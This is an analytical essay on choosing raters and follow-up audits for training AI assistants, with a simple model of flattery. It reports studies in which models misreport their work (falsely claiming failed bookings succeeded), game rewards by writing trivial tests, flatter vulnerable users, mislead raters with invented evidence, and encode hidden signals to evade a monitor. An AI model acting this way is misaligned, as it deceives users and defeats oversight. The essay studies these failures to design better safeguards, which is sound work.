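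Landesberg and Narayan report much larger savings from calibrating an LLM judge. With trusted labels for only 5% of the answers, their method ranked pairs of assistants correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. But their trusted labels came from another model, and real outcomes also depend on facts that neither model can read, so a company should expect to save less.

To check each new assistant against user outcomes, the company has to keep contacting a small random sample of users, so that every new version has its own follow-up. If the calibration no longer fits, the company should collect new labels or avoid reporting an average score.

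Missing replies can also bias the correction. If only 32% of users reply and they are unusually satisfied, as in the earlier example, the company will calibrate its labels to 75% instead of 60%. The labels will then appear to have been checked against real outcomes but will still be 15 points too high.

### Delay, cost and privacy

A follow-up after a year gives information about the assistant as it was a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models or rules between their two surveys. A company that replaces its model every few months would learn the one-year outcomes only after replacing the model they relate to, and the link between early signals and outcomes might also have changed by then.

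Each reply is also expensive. Participants in the Character.AI follow-up received $10 each, while the crowd workers who rated film dialogues received about £0.38 per dialogue. Phone calls add staff time. A company can follow up a larger share of conversations where mistakes could do more harm, such as those about medicine or debt, as long as it gives those users proportionally less weight in an overall average.

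Users' memories become less reliable with time. Users can record their plans and expectations at the end of the conversation, so that researchers can compare them with later answers. A record of the outcome, such as a new employment contract or a completed repayment, is better when researchers can get one. Even users who remember accurately may not judge independently, because they may still believe what the assistant told them.

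A follow-up also has to link a real person to a private conversation. Penda asked patients in advance for permission to call them and to use their data for research, and patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study period. Korom and colleagues received the data without names or phone numbers. Even so, Penda's staff found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000 clinical notes and had to remove them by hand.

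Recruitment sites also protect participants, because they can pass on messages without telling researchers who the participants are. In the Character.AI survey, however, the researchers lost touch with people who left the site. A company that has its users' email addresses can reach more of them, but the message may reveal private information if, for example, a colleague sees "Did you resign?" on a user's phone. The invitation should therefore mention only a short survey, and the question should appear after the user has signed in.

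## Choosing a rater when the assistant is trained on the ratings

If a company wants to train its assistant on users' answers to follow-up questions, those ratings have to meet a stricter standard than ratings used only for measurement. Training makes the assistant better at whatever earns a high score, and the assistant can earn one either by helping the user or by influencing the rater.

Users know their own goals and may later learn the outcome. But because the assistant talks to them, it can change what they believe and even what they want. Outside raters avoid much of that influence but know less about the user's goals and outcomes. A company choosing a rater therefore has to trade *observability*, meaning how much of the true benefit the rater can see, against resistance to manipulation.

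### Five possible raters

| Rater | What the rater sees | How the assistant can raise the rating without helping |
|---|---|---|
| User, at once | Own goal and circumstances, but no outcome | Flattery and false claims suited to this user |
| User, in hindsight | Also what happened afterwards | Changing what the user wants, so that the outcome pleases them |
| Log annotator | The text only | Writing that persuades most readers, and mistakes that the text does not reveal |
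| Annotator with context | The text, plus a written goal, a profile or tool records | The same, and shaping any context that the assistant helped to write |
| Rater shown a simulated outcome | The text and a prediction | Steering users toward decisions whose results the simulator overrates |

The trade-off applies even to the simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues propose, because the assistant can still steer the user's decision and the simulator has no private facts about the user.

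### When an outsider is the safer choice

Suppose the assistant can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the honest answer is better for the user by D. Training favours whichever answer the rater scores higher.

Assume that the user sees all of D, but that flattery adds b to the user's rating. The user then scores the honest answer higher by D − b, and chooses wrongly when D is less than b. An outsider sees only a share r of D, and flattery adds s to the outsider's rating. The outsider scores the honest answer higher by rD − s, and chooses wrongly when D is less than s/r.

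The user therefore errs whenever D is below b, and the outsider errs whenever D is below s/r. The outsider is safer only if

s/r < b

If the outsider sees half of the difference (r = 0.5), flattery must sway the outsider less than half as much as it sways the user.

The examples in the table assume that D is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across conversations. The average loss is the benefit users miss because the rater chose the flattering answer, averaged over all conversations.

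| Rater | Share of D seen | Effect of flattery | Errs when D is below | Conversations judged wrongly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Outsider, hardly swayed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Outsider, more easily swayed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Outsider with context | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.03 |

The second outsider is less easily swayed than the user but cannot see half of the honest answer's advantage, and so still makes more mistakes. The loss also grows faster than the number of mistakes, because the added mistakes involve larger differences. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the mistakes but multiplies the loss by nine.

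The share r depends on the conversation. In the resignation example, the harm from writing the letter at once depends on whether the user has decided to resign, which an outsider cannot tell from the log. There r is close to zero, so very little flattery is enough to mislead an outsider. The share can also be negative, as when an assistant writes that it has changed every order but has missed one. The visible text then makes the worse answer look better, and an outsider misjudges it even without flattery.

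Users don't always see all of D either. If a user sees only a share q of it, the outsider is safer when s/r is less than b/q. The customer whose T-shirt order the agent missed could not see the mistake, but an annotator with the tool records could have found it. In such tasks, an outsider can both see more and be harder to influence. The trade-off is most severe for personal decisions, where only the user may know the important facts.

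### Training on users' feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an assistant learns from users who reward the wrong things. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. After each round of conversations, training made replies with good ratings more likely and those with bad ratings less likely.

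At first, almost all of the model's replies were unproblematic, apart from some of its advice about risky choices. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from booking.

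The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations reward good advice. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from details about their character and encouraged them, while treating the other 98% appropriately. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

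The model of flattery above shows why recognizing these users matters so much. Suppose flattery adds b to the ratings of 2% of users and nothing to the rest. An assistant that flatters everyone gains 0.02b on average and loses D, so flattery has a net benefit only if b is more than 50 times D. If the assistant can identify the 2% and flatter only them, b only has to be greater than D.

Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. It can learn what works on annotators in general, but it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. This advantage disappears when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages give the assistant information about them.

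One compromise is to train on users' ratings but have an outside rater reject bad conversations first. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini as the outside rater. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some settings, but no version worked well in all of them. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

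The weakness of a filter is that training still rewards the assistant for pleasing the user. The outsider removes only the flattering answers with visible faults, so training favours those whose faults the outsider can't see, and therefore favours conversations with a low r. When the outsider's own rating is the reward, pleasing the user raises the reward only if it also impresses the outsider.

These experiments used small models, but the same behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to give exploitable feedback.

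Later work shows that real people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

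In the other two experiments, people imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. A single sycophantic reply made them feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and made them 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. Telling them whether the reply came from a person or an AI did not significantly change the effect on their judgment. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, so users may be most easily influenced when they think the advice is neutral.

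The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if the online community judged them correctly. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they show that participants rewarded flattery but not how much training on those ratings would increase it.

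Evidence from ordinary use supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might weaken a user's ability to judge or act for themselves. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on someone who was not there, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common on subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

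Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This may be partly because people who want validation are more likely to receive it and also give more generous ratings. The study examined conversations, so it measured this potential rather than the effects on users' lives. But a company that trained on these ratings would still reward conversations with more of this potential, whatever the reason for the higher ratings. The risk also exists outside experiments, as OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable ChatGPT update in 2025 shows.

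### When outsiders are misled

Outsiders can be persuaded too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They were experienced readers or programmers and were paid more for correct judgments.

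RLHF made raters approve more answers but barely improved the share that were correct. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

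Raters kept up their effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on passages as before and spending slightly longer on programs. But the assistant's arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a rater wrote.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

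Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, which suggests that access to the full passages accounted for much of the improvement. They found that roughly a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human ratings. The original percentages are therefore weak evidence about how much normal RLHF misleads annotators. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

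A reward model without the passage has an r close to zero, so training can reward little except persuasion. With the passage, being right becomes an easier way to earn a high score. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgment, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Raters who are too suspicious of what they can't see can cause overjustification instead. In another toy example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater prefers a short log. But a suspicious rater who sees no message assumes the assistant skipped the installation. RLHF then trains the assistant to prove it did the work by printing a long report that nobody wants.

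The modified version of RLHF that accounts for what the rater cannot see found the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to distinguish a good goal from a bad one, however many were collected. The method also needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real annotator reading a long conversation. Small errors in the description cause only small errors in the result if the ratings contain enough information. Lang and colleagues also suggest more practical options, such as mixing in some costly ratings from people who can see everything, or letting raters question the assistant about what it did.

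Later experiments with language models have supported the theory. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, and it learned deceptive inflation, the other problem that Lang and colleagues predicted.

An outsider may also miss something that is plainly in the text. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The researchers measured how often the replies *endorsed* the person's view, meaning that they agreed with the person's explanation of events or moral judgment of others. Replies written as a friend endorsed the person's view more often than the default replies did, and replies written as a therapist did so less often. Both were more comforting than the default.

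The difference hardly affected ratings from 94 people without clinical training. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness on average and the therapist's 2.78. When asked about endorsement directly, a majority of them spotted it in only 18 of the 30 cases (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Two LLM judges given detailed definitions did better, and their endorsement scores agreed with the trained raters' average at weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65.

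The 94 people were outsiders reading someone else's post, not users seeking support, as the paper's title suggests. The result therefore shows that keeping raters out of the conversation is not enough. Specific questions and training can help them see more of D, but even the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40). Agreeing with a poster can also be the right response if they were treated badly, and an outsider who has only one side of the story may not know whether they were. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone's later well-being.

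### Outcomes judged by a changed user

Waiting for the outcome protects against some false claims, because the user eventually discovers that the television does not have 8K resolution, but it doesn't protect against an assistant that changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly but feeling satisfied, so a follow-up would record a success.

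The problem is which of a person's preferences should count. Let θ stand for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they judge an action, and let R_θ be the score they would give it in that state. Over T steps, there are at least three ways to add up the scores:

initial preferences: R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + … + R_θ₀(step T)

preferences at the time: R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₁(step 2) + … + R_θ₍T−1₎(step T)

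final preferences: R_θT(step 1) + R_θT(step 2) + … + R_θT(step T)

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his existing preferences, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Counting only his final preferences gives an assistant even more freedom to change him, because his original objection is ignored. A hindsight rating is close to this, since the user judges everything by the preferences they ended up with.

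Initial preferences look safer, and a goal written down in advance records some of them. But serving them can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him those theories and draw him back if he began to doubt them. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing.

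Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans helps only partly. A short planning horizon removes the reward for influence that takes many steps or produces results late, but not for clickbait, which works immediately. It also keeps the assistant from taking into account the trust it will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. One of the most cautious allows the assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no assistant. Under that rule, the assistant could do nothing for Bob. The researchers still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help one another without settling the question.

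Their argument is theoretical, and they built the examples to make the conflict clear. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues provided evidence that the worry is realistic. If one conversation can change how justified people feel about their own behaviour, it can also change how they answer a follow-up question about its consequences. The experiments did not test whether the change lasts for weeks.

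### Rewarding merit that a rater can foresee

One response is to stop rewarding outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It addresses plans whose steps look harmless separately but together produce an undeserved reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for later ones. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

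ordinary credit for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credit for step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must judge each action before seeing its results. Suppose an assistant uses its first reply to persuade a user to want something that is easy to provide, then provides it in its second. Ordinary training rewards the first reply for the high rating that follows the second. Under MONA, the first reply is rewarded only if the overseer expects it to help.

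In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that even a bad program could pass. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, although nationality predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants.

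In the loan experiment, the researchers also tried basing approval on an outcome, the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back because they led to decisions that scored well. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing simulated outcomes to raters. Farquhar's group ranks the overseer's predictions among the safest sources of approval and puts simulated outcomes closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

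However, the two methods address different problems. Liang and colleagues were trying to solve the problem of a single reply that flatters the rater, which is also the problem in the s/r model. MONA does not address it, as Farquhar and colleagues say. MONA needs an overseer who can already resist flattery within one reply, and it still rewards the assistant for making an action look more promising to that overseer than it is.

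MONA also limits performance, because an assistant can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In conversation, an odd opening question might reliably lead to better decisions, but an overseer who saw no point in it would not approve it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems small enough to manage by monitoring. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

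### Combining raters

No rater in the table is both well informed and hard to influence, but a company can give different raters different jobs. In one design, users write down their goal before the conversation, including what they have already decided. An outside annotator reads that note, the log and the tool records, and rates each reply by how much it should help. The company then follows up with a random sample of users, but uses their answers only to audit the assistant, not as a reward.

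The written goal and tool records raise r. Suppose flattery adds s = 0.2 to the annotator's rating. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the annotator errs when D is below 0.25 instead of 0.4. But context can also make the annotator easier to sway. If a moving account of the user's situation raised s to 0.32, the threshold would return to 0.4. A short factual note is therefore better than a full profile, and much better than a memory the assistant wrote.

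The table tests the design on four things that an assistant might learn to do in the resignation example.

| What the assistant does | Outside rating with the written goal | Follow-up audit |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's decision | Rewards it only if the annotator is swayed too | Finds it if the praise leads to worse decisions |
| Writes letters for undecided users | Penalizes it if the note says the user is undecided | Finds more resignations than in a comparison group |
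| Gives advice that sounds sensible but works out badly | Rewards it | Finds the bad results |
| Persuades the user to want something else | May penalize it if the pressure is visible in the text | Misses it if it relies on the user's opinion |

The last row is the hardest because users can also change their goals for good reasons. It helps if the note includes the reason behind the request. If the user decides to wait, "I want to leave without running out of money" still applies, unlike "I want a resignation letter". In the audit, records such as employment and savings are harder to influence than the user's opinion of the decision, but they aren't enough to determine whether the user is better off.

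The audit is more useful if its results stay out of training. Once users' later answers become a reward, training rewards the assistant for influencing those answers, and the company loses its independent way to check for this. The company can still learn from the audit. If follow-up shows that annotators overrate immediate resignation letters, the company can explain this to them. The assistant is then trained on ratings from people who understand why the correction is right, which is close to the approval in MONA. Rewarding each conversation based on its user's later answer would bypass their judgment.

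Audit results can also enter training by accident. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions, audits each with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and releases the one with the best result. By luck alone, the winner will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Auditing it again with a fresh sample of users would correct for the luck, but choosing the version whose users sound happiest would still favour versions that are good at influencing users to sound happy. The more often the company chooses this way, the more the audit works like a training reward.

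Keeping outcomes out of training is least necessary when a program can check the result and the assistant can't alter the check. For example, a program can check whether a flight booking exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the customer believes. Even then, the check may cover only part of what the customer wanted. The programming experiment in *MONA* also shows the danger of letting a model write its own tests.

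Random follow-up can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 10% of users normally regret a decision, and a new version raises this to 60% among the 2% who are most easily influenced. The overall rate rises only to 11%. With 500 follow-ups, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the audit would probably miss the increase. Only about ten of the 500 people would belong to the group. If the assistant can recognize such users from what they write, the company may be able to as well, and can follow up with more of them. With 200 such users of each version, a rise from 10% to 60% would be unmistakable.
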